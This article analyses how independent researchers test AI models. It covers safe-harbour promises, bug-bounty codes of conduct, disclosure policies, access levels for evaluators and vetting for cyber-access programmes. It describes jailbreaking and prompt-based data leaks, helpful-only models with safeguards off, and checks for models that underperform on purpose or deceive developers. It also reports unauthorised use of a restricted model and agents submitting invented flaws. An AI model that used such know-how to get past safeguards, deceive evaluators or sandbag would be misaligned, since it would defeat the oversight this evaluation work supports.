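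The 2022 text requires a researcher to make a good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines. The AI text adds a condition about reporting, making its specific promises for research "reported to us while this program is active". Read literally, this leaves out a researcher who tries to jailbreak a chatbot, fails and reports nothing. A court might not read it so strictly, but a careful tester would send a short report even after finding no flaw. HackerOne's own guidance warns against tying protection to the moment a researcher submits a report, because that leaves earlier work in doubt.

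The same guidance says that organisations should not decide unilaterally whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practice. These rules are sensible, but they appear in HackerOne's explanation and not in the statement that an organisation adopts, so a researcher could cite them in a dispute but could not be certain that they bind anyone.

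### Who has adopted it

New programmes on HackerOne get the 2022 text automatically, but organisations have to opt in to the AI text. When HackerOne introduced the 2022 text, Computer Weekly named the travel company Kayak, the software company GitLab and Yahoo as the first to try it. HackerOne's announcement of the AI text named no adopters. It listed Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense among the company's customers, but customers have not necessarily adopted the text.

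The available count, from pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), covers the older text, which appeared in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account (29%). Pwnkit makes an automated testing tool and has not published its underlying data, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, if fewer than a third of programmes had adopted the older text after more than three years, even fewer had probably adopted the AI text after less than four months.

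Anthropic does not appear to be one of them. HackerOne's public record for Anthropic's bug bounty, dated 7 May 2026, has a field for each safe harbour, and both are empty. The record for the programme that Anthropic had just closed listed the 2022 text as adopted, even though that programme's policy let Anthropic alone decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Testers therefore still need to read a company's policy when its programme has a HackerOne badge.

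### The EU's term against retaliation

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and provides for independent external evaluators to access them after release. Developers that sign the chapter promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, whether by legal means such as lawsuits or technical means such as account bans.

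To be protected, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission, or deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety. They must not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data anyway, they may collect only what they need, must not spread it, and must delete it as soon as the law allows. They also must not use their findings to threaten anyone, although publishing on an agreed timetable does not count as a threat.

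Finally, evaluators have to follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. Under the Code, that procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. In its bug bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written confirmation before disclosing a vulnerability but sets no deadline for giving it.

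Most independent testers will get little protection from this term, because it covers evaluators who have received access under the Code. It probably does not cover a researcher who opens an ordinary account and sends hostile prompts.

### Could an attacker pose as a researcher?

A developer might reasonably worry that promises like these will help attackers, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing whether the model provides them.

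Longpre and colleagues reply that protection can depend on how researchers behave, judged afterwards, rather than on who they say they are. To qualify, researchers would have to stay within the scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A thief who sells stolen records meets none of these conditions, whatever they claimed at the start, so the developer can still sue.

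In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend "targeted" safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, on condition that auditors comply with established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone causes harm and nobody is held responsible.

This is a convincing answer to the worry about lawsuits, because a criminal is unlikely to have been relying on the developer's promise. A statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee makes this point about bug bounty programmes, arguing that criminals attack whenever they like and gain nothing by joining one.

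The reply works less well for account bans. A ban can stop misuse while it is happening, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards, so the developer loses little by judging the researcher's conduct before suing. If a model has already given an impostor useful instructions for making a pathogen, finding bad faith later won't undo that. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer can keep the model's filters on but agrees to leave an account open when its owner keeps trying to get past them.

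Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways round this difficulty. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse under their access keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as a go-between for research on its social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans, and developers would check a flagged account's activity against the plan before suspending the account. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

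Both suggestions bring back some identity checks, which the legal safe harbour avoids. They would also favour people at recognised institutions, since the authors' outline of the registration scheme includes a question about whether the account belongs to one. These drawbacks seem acceptable for tests involving biological weapons. They are harder to justify for tests of whether a chatbot insults people, because an impostor would gain almost nothing. The authors said that the trade-off between wider access and misuse needed more empirical study.

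Judging a tester's conduct afterwards also requires a standard. Brundage and colleagues and HackerOne both refer to best practice, but in 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed widely about when to notify a company and how much of a method to publish. An honest tester could follow one view and later be judged by another. Specific conditions, such as those in the EU Code, give testers more certainty than a general reference to best practice.

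### What a promise cannot do

A developer can give up its own claims against a researcher but not anyone else's, as both HackerOne texts acknowledge. A cloud host can still enforce its rules, and a person whose data the test exposes can still complain to a regulator or sue.

Prosecutors can disregard the promise too, although it may influence them. GitHub, a site for sharing software code, tells researchers that it will not report good-faith violations of its bounty policy to the police and that it regards research under the policy as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since the offence requires a lack of authorisation, such a statement from the computer's owner would be useful evidence for the defence.

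Suppose the hospital with the booking chatbot runs a programme on HackerOne and adopts the AI safe harbour text. The hospital first has to check the programme's scope, because adopting a safe harbour does not add systems to that scope. If the scope lists only the hospital's website, the researcher should get the chatbot added before testing it.

With the chatbot in scope, the researcher can try to make it reveal another patient's booking without fear of a lawsuit from the hospital. If a real booking appears, the researcher should stop and report it. Collecting more records as further proof could count as taking sensitive data, and the researcher could lose the hospital's protection. The hospital's promise does not bind the patient whose booking appeared, so that patient could still complain.

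The same researcher could also check whether the chatbot gives some groups of patients poorer advice about medicines. The 2022 text would probably not cover this test, because such a flaw need not involve security. The AI text does cover it, so the researcher's protection probably depends on whether the hospital has adopted that text.

The hospital's promise doesn't bind the developer of the model, and the developer's own safe harbour probably wouldn't cover the test. Anthropic's safe harbour excludes adversarial testing of models. OpenAI's 2024 promise required researchers to use only their own accounts, and the chatbot runs on the hospital's account.

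## What must a tester do and not do?

A developer's promise not to sue protects only testers who keep to its conditions. For testers who seek rewards for finding flaws, many of those conditions come from a bounty platform. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* binds everyone who tests through the company because it is part of the contract that testers accept when they sign up (HackerOne, 2026).

Organisations that specialise in evaluating AI models often write their own rules. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. Both mostly cover what happens to the results, whereas much of HackerOne's code covers how testers behave during the test. This is probably because bounty hunters often attack live systems with customers, while an evaluator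 may be testing a model that nobody uses yet.

A code of conduct may also have little to do with testing. The code for Huntr, a bug-bounty community for AI software, mainly covers manners, confidentiality and eligibility in its online workspace, so members have to look elsewhere for rules on scope.

### Scope and harm to users

HackerOne requires testers to read each programme's policy before they start and to stay within its scope, even if they find a way into another system. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* forbid testers to use exposed credentials to widen their scope. If the hospital's chatbot reveals a password for the appointment database, for example, the researcher may not log in to see what else is there.

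Within the scope, testers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to show its impact. Copying a whole database, for example, would be unsafe testing. Testers also need the customer's permission to change live data, disrupt a service or send phishing emails to the customer's staff. If they are unsure, they must ask first.

Testers must prove what they found. HackerOne closes reports that lack a demonstration or that nobody can reproduce. A chatbot's answers vary, so a reviewer who tries the same message twice could miss a real leak. The tester should therefore say how many attempts it took to produce the leak.

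### Personal data and dangerous outputs

HackerOne's testers must get a person's explicit consent before publishing data that could identify them. Transluce has a looser rule, under which it may redact sensitive personal information it discovers.

HackerOne's code of conduct bars testers from posting violent, obscene or unlawful content anywhere on the platform, even in a report. But a report needs convincing proof, and if the flaw is that a chatbot writes such content, the best proof may be the text that the tester isn't allowed to submit. The code doesn't resolve this conflict, so a careful tester would describe the output and ask the programme how to send the rest of the evidence.

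The three texts differ most on the following points.

| | HackerOne | Transluce | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous details | Testers may not post violent or unlawful content, even in reports | May withhold details likely to do more harm than good | Withholds hazardous details, guided by a set list, outside advice or both |
| Conflicts of interest | People who work on a customer's programme may not assess their own reports | Has a separate independence policy | Discloses funding and other conflicts; accepts no payment that depends on results |
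| Who decides on publication | The organisation running the programme | Transluce, unless a contract prevents it | SecureBio, after the developer has identified confidential business information |
| Limit on secrecy | None | Generally 60 days for security vulnerabilities in public systems | None stated |
| Warning others affected | Testers may not contact the customer's own customers | May tell other developers and hosting platforms | Not covered |

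### Testing with AI agents

Many testers now use AI agents to search for flaws. HackerOne encourages responsible use of AI but does not let agents, which it calls "hackbots", run fully autonomously. A human expert must investigate and confirm each suspected vulnerability before submitting it. The person operating the agent receives any reward and is responsible for what the agent does, including any traffic it sends outside the scope.

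The human check that HackerOne describes comes just before the report, which may be too late to prevent harm. An agent left running overnight could cancel a real patient's appointment hours before anyone looks at its findings. The code also forbids such damage, but operators have to work out for themselves how to prevent it.

HackerOne also prohibits reporting claims that an AI has invented, such as a flaw at a web address that doesn't exist, and submitting large numbers of weak reports. According to pwnkit, the software project curl announced in late 2025 that it would close its bounty programme because it was receiving too many poor AI-generated reports.

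Since May 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have set extra rules for companies, people testing on their behalf and anyone a third party pays to test. These testers must use a labelled account, and the account's owner must verify their identity every 12 months. They must tell HackerOne if they are acting for a client. They must not enter confidential information from the platform into third-party AI tools unless HackerOne or the customer allows it. This rule could be an obstacle for a start-up whose agent runs on another company's model, since the agent would normally send that model whatever it reads.

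HackerOne's terms do not require commercial testers to declare when an agent produced their submission, although Pwnkit reported such a requirement. The label on the account shows that the tester is acting commercially, not how they found the flaw.

Individual programmes can be stricter than the platform. Of the 590 that pwnkit examined in May 2026, 131 banned automated tools, 198 discouraged or limited them, 259 didn't mention them, and only two explicitly allowed them. Pwnkit sorted the policies by searching for key words, so it may have misclassified some. It also warned testers not to assume that tools are allowed when a policy doesn't mention them. That is sensible advice for anyone running a scanner that sends thousands of requests, but it seems too cautious for AI use in general, because HackerOne's code encourages people to use AI to find vulnerabilities.

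### A reporting system for AI flaws

In March 2025, 34 authors proposed a system for reporting flaws, designed for AI. Longpre and Appel summarised the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, where they wrote that researchers often didn't know what to report, when to report it or whom to tell. Many reported nothing, and others told only one developer, although similar models often share the same flaw.

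The group wrote a checklist to help outside evaluators do good-faith research and report flaws responsibly. It also designed a standard form, the AI Flaw Report, which asks for:

- the system and the relevant times;
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it;
- the policies that the flaw violates;
- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first;
- for unwanted outputs, figures on how often they appear in response to relevant prompts.

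The hospital's researcher might report that on 12 March the chatbot revealed an invented patient's booking in 4 of 200 conversations, contrary to the hospital's privacy policy. The frequency helps the hospital judge how urgent the problem is. A reviewer can also tell from it that reproducing the problem may take dozens of conversations.

The group wanted developers to offer "flaw bounties", rewards for finding safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security bugs. It also wanted developers to publish rules of engagement and offer a legal safe harbour to researchers who followed them. Testers would be able to report flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the developer reproduced and fixed them. Many companies offered only an email address for reports, which Longpre and Appel considered inadequate.

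Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and pass them on to everyone affected, including developers and their data suppliers. A researcher outside the industry can't easily do this, because companies don't always tell the public which models their products use.

Parts of the plan now exist in some form, such as OpenAI's safety bounty and HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research. It is unclear how many testers use the standard form.

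The coordination centre appears to have made the least progress. Transluce's August 2026 policy mentions no central body, and Transluce decides for itself which other developers to warn. On HackerOne, someone who finds a flaw affecting a customer may not contact that customer's own customers or users, so a researcher who reports a model's flaw there can't warn other hospitals whose chatbots use the same model.

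### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce gives developers different notice for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. It classes a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. It classes most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards as behavioural flaws, including manipulation, hate speech and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

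If Transluce found that the hospital's chatbot revealed strangers' bookings, it would presumably class this as a security vulnerability. Nobody wants the leak, a stalker could exploit it, and the hospital could fix it by restricting the chatbot's access to the logged-in patient's bookings. Transluce would generally tell those responsible for the system first. If the chatbot was open to the public, Transluce would then generally wait no more than 60 days before publishing. It would wait longer only if both sides agreed and those responsible were making a good-faith effort to fix the leak.

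Now suppose the chatbot tends to agree with patients who say they want to double their dose. Transluce lists this behaviour, called sycophancy, as a behavioural flaw, so its policy does not guarantee advance notice. Transluce would consider whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that a chatbot is too agreeable, while patients and hospitals could use the information to choose a safer product. Transluce might well publish at once. If the hospital could solve the problem by adding one instruction, a short warning before publication would make more sense.

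Transluce gives universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, as an example of a security vulnerability because they are severe. But its definition also requires a feasible fix, and a developer may only be able to make a jailbreak less reliable. A strict reading could therefore exclude some of the most dangerous cases, though Transluce probably doesn't intend this, given its example.

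The policy has several exceptions. Transluce may hold back some of the attack messages so that it can later check whether a fix works on more than the published examples. It may give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. A confidentiality agreement that Transluce signed to get privileged access can also override the 60-day limit, so outsiders may wait longest to hear about flaws in the systems Transluce has the most access to.

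### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum is a network of organisations that test AI independently. Under requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, evaluators must publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it.

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must at least be able to send the model any questions they choose, and ideally they would also see its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

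The standard also covers payment that depends on the outcome (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). Individuals must stand aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company under evaluation (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge something, it must disclose this in its public report. It asks companies to cover its costs for some jobs and takes no money for others, and it discloses the arrangement in either case.

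Fees that don't depend on the result remove the most obvious reason to please a client, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators could have to disclose relevant financial, professional and personal conflicts, a requirement modelled on the rules for auditing firms.

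AEF-1 sets conditions for a particular evaluation, but Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access. In a 2025 joint exercise between national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show that they ran any of the models themselves. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that controlling a test's design gave evaluators at most partial independence when someone else controlled the computers, funding and access.

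It is unclear how many organisations have adopted the standard. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* event page lists speakers from METR, RAND and other research groups for the launch, but this doesn't show that their organisations adopted it. Transluce's disclosure policy refers to only one of the standard's requirements.

Organisations also seem to judge for themselves whether they have adopted the standard. SecureBio explains how it meets the standard but mentions no outside check, and Kalkar and colleagues write that there are not yet criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators. Readers can check some of SecureBio's promises, for example by looking in its reports for the model version and the source of funding, but they can't see whether an evaluator's spouse owns shares in the developer.

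### The dispute over publication

HackerOne requires testers to get the programme's explicit approval before they publish any details of a finding, even if the programme has already fixed the flaw or rejected the report. A company could therefore decide that a finding isn't a real flaw and still stop the researcher from describing it. Delay is reasonable while developers fix a flaw, so that attackers don't hear about it first, but HackerOne's rule has no time limit. In a private programme, testers may not even reveal that the programme exists. HackerOne does allow legally protected reports to government agencies.

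The case for waiting is weaker when there is no clean fix. If nobody knows how to stop a chatbot from agreeing with patients about their doses, keeping the problem secret for 60 days mostly delays a warning to patients. Publication can also pressure a developer to act. Nasr and colleagues reported a training-data leak to OpenAI, which acted on it only after they published, although that is a single case.

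Some flaws that can't be fixed should stay partly secret. Suppose a tester finds a way to get weapon instructions from a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer can't repair those copies, so publishing the method would help attackers and give defenders little they could use. Transluce's policy lets it withhold such details indefinitely. Transluce could still tell the public that the model is unsafe.

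Findings from evaluators with privileged access may reveal how a company builds its models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic added that it couldn't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive.

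Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argued for publicly reported assessments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). SecureBio publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate, because it worries that a company's summary could take its findings out of context. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. This seems a fair compromise, though readers still have to trust SecureBio's account of what it left out.

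Kalkar and colleagues would rely less on that trust. They propose giving the full report to the company and to a body that oversees evaluators. Regulators or courts would see it when the company has to correct something, and the public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. A company could dispute a finding before a panel of other evaluators, but unresolved problems would stay on the record. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a clean result by withholding information.

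## Who is given deeper access, and how are they vetted?

The access a developer grants limits what an evaluator can conclude. An evaluator with an ordinary account can find out how a released model behaves with its safeguards on. Finding out what the model could do without those safeguards requires privileged access, meaning more access than an ordinary customer has, and the developer usually decides who gets it.

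Developers give deeper access to people who examine the model itself, such as third-party evaluators. They also give it to security professionals who use the model as a tool, because the ordinary version refuses some hacking work that clients have authorised. Evaluators usually negotiate an agreement with the developer, while security professionals fill in an application.

### What each step lets a tester learn

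Testers might want to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. If they ask from an ordinary account and the model refuses, they learn that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model has the skill. A limit on how many requests an account can send may also leave them with too few answers to draw a confident conclusion.

Access before release gives the developer a chance to act on what testers find. The developer may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and switch off the filters around it. Testers can then see what the model is able to do when it doesn't refuse. If they can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, they are better able to tell whether it can't do a task or is holding back.

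The testers described so far have only black-box access, meaning they send messages and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. For example, the developer may show testers log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. If a model has a 2% chance of starting its answer with "yes", a tester who asks 50 times has more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester could read the 2% figure from a single response. Grey-box testers may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that no prompt had revealed.

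White-box access lets testers inspect and change the model's internal signals while it runs. They can look for hidden behaviour that their questions didn't trigger, or signs that the model is underperforming on purpose.

### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these kinds of model access with the information and time an evaluator also needs. It defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

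| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, versions from earlier in training, chain of thought and the option to switch filters off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds a full view of the model's internals, fine-tuning towards any goal the tester sets, and direct access to the filters |
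| Information | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, and brief statements about the developer's own tests | Adds non-public settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Adds the contents of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
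| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk new model | A large jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the results |
| Matching term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The terms in the last row come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what access is appropriate for a particular model. Charnock and colleagues tried to work this out by reading the Code's provisions together. For instance, evaluators who monitor a model after release must have access to the versions with the fewest safety measures and to the chain of thought. They argue that providing the same access before release would cost about as much and be about as risky, so the minimum for pre-release evaluation should include it too.

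That inference is sensible, but a developer could dispute it. The researchers acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and warn that following "best practice" or "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply with it.

Testing has often fallen short even of AL1. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, but AL1 calls for at least four working weeks. The researchers match AL1 to "best practice", but by this they mean what they think the Code requires more than what evaluators usually get.

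The evidence for AL2 is less complete. Developers had offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how a model picks its words at various times, but the researchers' sources for this date from 2022 and 2023. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters, with details of known weaknesses. The researchers consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers.

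No outside evaluator appears to have tested a closed model with white-box access, and no developer appears to have allowed more than 20 business days for testing. These findings are based on public information up to January 2026, so some evaluators may have had better access in private or gained it since.

### Testers whom the developer picks

The simplest way to control access is to invite people. Anthropic (2025) ran an invite-only bounty until May 2025, then began another to test its filters on the new Claude Opus 4. Anyone could apply for an invitation through a form. Anthropic said it limited the number of participants so that it could give them timely feedback.

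Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026, announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), an extension of the company's own red team. In the first part of the scheme, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on how they spend it. The Alignment Research Group at New York University received $25,000, according to NYU (2026), and Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received the same amount, according to that university (Pistorius, 2026).

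For the second part, Microsoft is recruiting specialists to join its red-teaming exercises, including people who know particular languages, regions or types of attack. This could bring in testers a corporate team would overlook. But Microsoft doesn't explain in its announcement how specialists can apply, what it will check, which models they will see or what it will log. The gifts also come with no stated level of access, and a lab that wants to test an unreleased model still has to arrange that separately.

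Each government institute negotiates its access with the developer rather than applying for it. *The New Framework* (McCann, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let CAISI and AISI test their most advanced systems for risks to national security and public safety. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with CAISI, the American institute, on test methods and shared datasets, and research with AISI on high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

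These institutes may be given access to a model with its safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and that a private evaluation company tested other Claude models in the same way. Some of those tests led to incidents, and Anthropic wanted an outside review. By September it had signed an agreement with METR and was assembling transcripts to share, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Reading transcripts of past tests is also privileged access, even for a reviewer who never queries the model.

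### Verified security professionals

Far more people can apply to the programmes for security work. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and soon added tiers for people willing to undergo more checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of a product range called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

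| Tier | Who may apply | What the developer asks for | What members may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Respond to incidents, analyse malware, confirm suspected vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, with up to 75 users | Also evidence of expertise and stricter security, including background checks on staff | Carry out authorised penetration tests and develop attack tools |
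| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, with up to 25 users | Also proof that they may test critical systems; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | Attack critical systems, such as power grids, with authorisation |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | From individuals, proof of identity and a physical security key | Review code, analyse malware, respond to incidents, check patches |
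| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses only | May include details of the organisation's security skills and planned work | Carry out advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |

Anthropic offers its strongest Mythos models in every access tier and varies the work they will help with. OpenAI also varies which models have relaxed safeguards. In the Daybreak Blue tier, an individual gets fewer refusals from some older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Only organisations approved for Daybreak Red can have Astra's safeguards relaxed.

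Both companies check individuals' identities. Anthropic asks for a passport, driving licence or similar document, and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI's checks include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The physical key OpenAI requires makes it harder for a thief to use a verified person's account, and a member who no longer has a suitable key registered can lose access.

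For Anthropic's tiers, organisations themselves attest that they have the required security controls, such as replacing the keys that connect software to the model at least every seven days. Other evidence is easier to check. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic asks for links to independent sources and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

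At both companies, members still need permission from the owner of the system under test. Anthropic's programme relaxes only its cyber safeguards, so those on biological research stay in place. Members also need separate authorisation to jailbreak Claude.

A firm approved by Anthropic can use its access on its own systems, but it needs a second approval to serve customers. Usually, the firm's staff run the model, and the customer receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but they may not pass their access on to customers.

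By default, Anthropic keeps members' data so that it can look for misuse, and requires that people be able to review what its automated monitoring flags. This may conflict with a penetration tester's promise to keep a client's weaknesses secret. Organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without Anthropic retaining their data. Anthropic has also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control.

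Approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt an organisation from data retention, which OpenAI treats separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted model, an approved organisation must also connect from a network address on an agreed list.

A skilled person who works alone may not qualify under these rules, even with a client's signed permission. Suppose the researcher who tested the hospital's chatbot is hired to look for holes in the hospital's web server, using Claude. As an individual, the researcher can get only Defense Access, which doesn't list penetration testing among its uses. The researcher could set up a company and apply for Red Team Access, but without an accreditation, a vulnerability credit or similar proof in the company's name, the company would need to be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers.

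### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026 several people reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without approval. Anthropic had restricted the model to a small group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release. It wanted the companies behind important software to find and fix its vulnerabilities first.

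Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the group gained access partly through that person's credentials.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are fairly strong evidence that they had access. Other parts of the story rest on the word of an unnamed source, who claimed, according to The Decoder, that the group had used Mythos only for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

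Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Fortune (2026) wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed exactly how the users got in, whether it had cut them off or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

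If Bloomberg's account is right, the weak point was a company that had privileged access to test models. Three months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had written that outside evaluators were unlikely to leak a developer's secrets. No one has reported that the forum users stole the model itself, but they could use it, which Anthropic had tried to prevent.

An employee of a vetted company may still misuse their login. Anthropic's current rules for Red Team Access partly address this risk by admitting only members of the team named in the application, requiring them to use devices that the organisation controls, and requiring the organisation to attest that it runs background checks. A dishonest employee could meet all these requirements, so the developer also needs to contain the test environment and watch for unusual use.

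### Who should choose the examiners?

Vetting makes most sense when evaluators get a model with its safeguards off. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a "helpful-only" version to plan a cyberattack. Some checks on identity and purpose therefore seem unavoidable, even though they exclude some honest people.

Developers usually do the vetting themselves, which is a problem because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason not to embarrass its developer. Longpre and colleagues objected in 2024 that companies were choosing who evaluated them, and companies still do so at most levels of access above an ordinary account. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. That discretion would matter more for an evaluator judging Anthropic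 than it does for a penetration tester judging a client's network.

Mistakes in vetting can also be hard to correct. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, with better evidence.

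Location can limit a tester's access as much as lacking an employer. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and a foreign company may hesitate to apply for an Anthropic tier whose review involves the US government. Microsoft's alliance is more international, but its known academic members all belong to universities.

Governments sometimes overrule a developer's choice of who gets access. Anthropic withdrew Mythos and the related model Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs. US officials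 had also grown concerned about a South Korean telecoms company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what "principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing between models, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Anthropic has since reopened access to Mythos through its verification programme, but the episode suggests that passing a developer's checks doesn't guarantee a foreign evaluator continued access.

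Several safeguards would make it safer to give more evaluators deeper access. Charnock and colleagues favour structured access, in which evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled connection while the model stays on the developer's servers. Developers could also issue accounts that expire automatically, show each evaluator only what the job requires and log every file they open. For the most sensitive material, evaluators could work in a supervised room at the developer's office. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that keep each side's data private, might eventually allow deeper access, but they still require all parties to be online at the same time.

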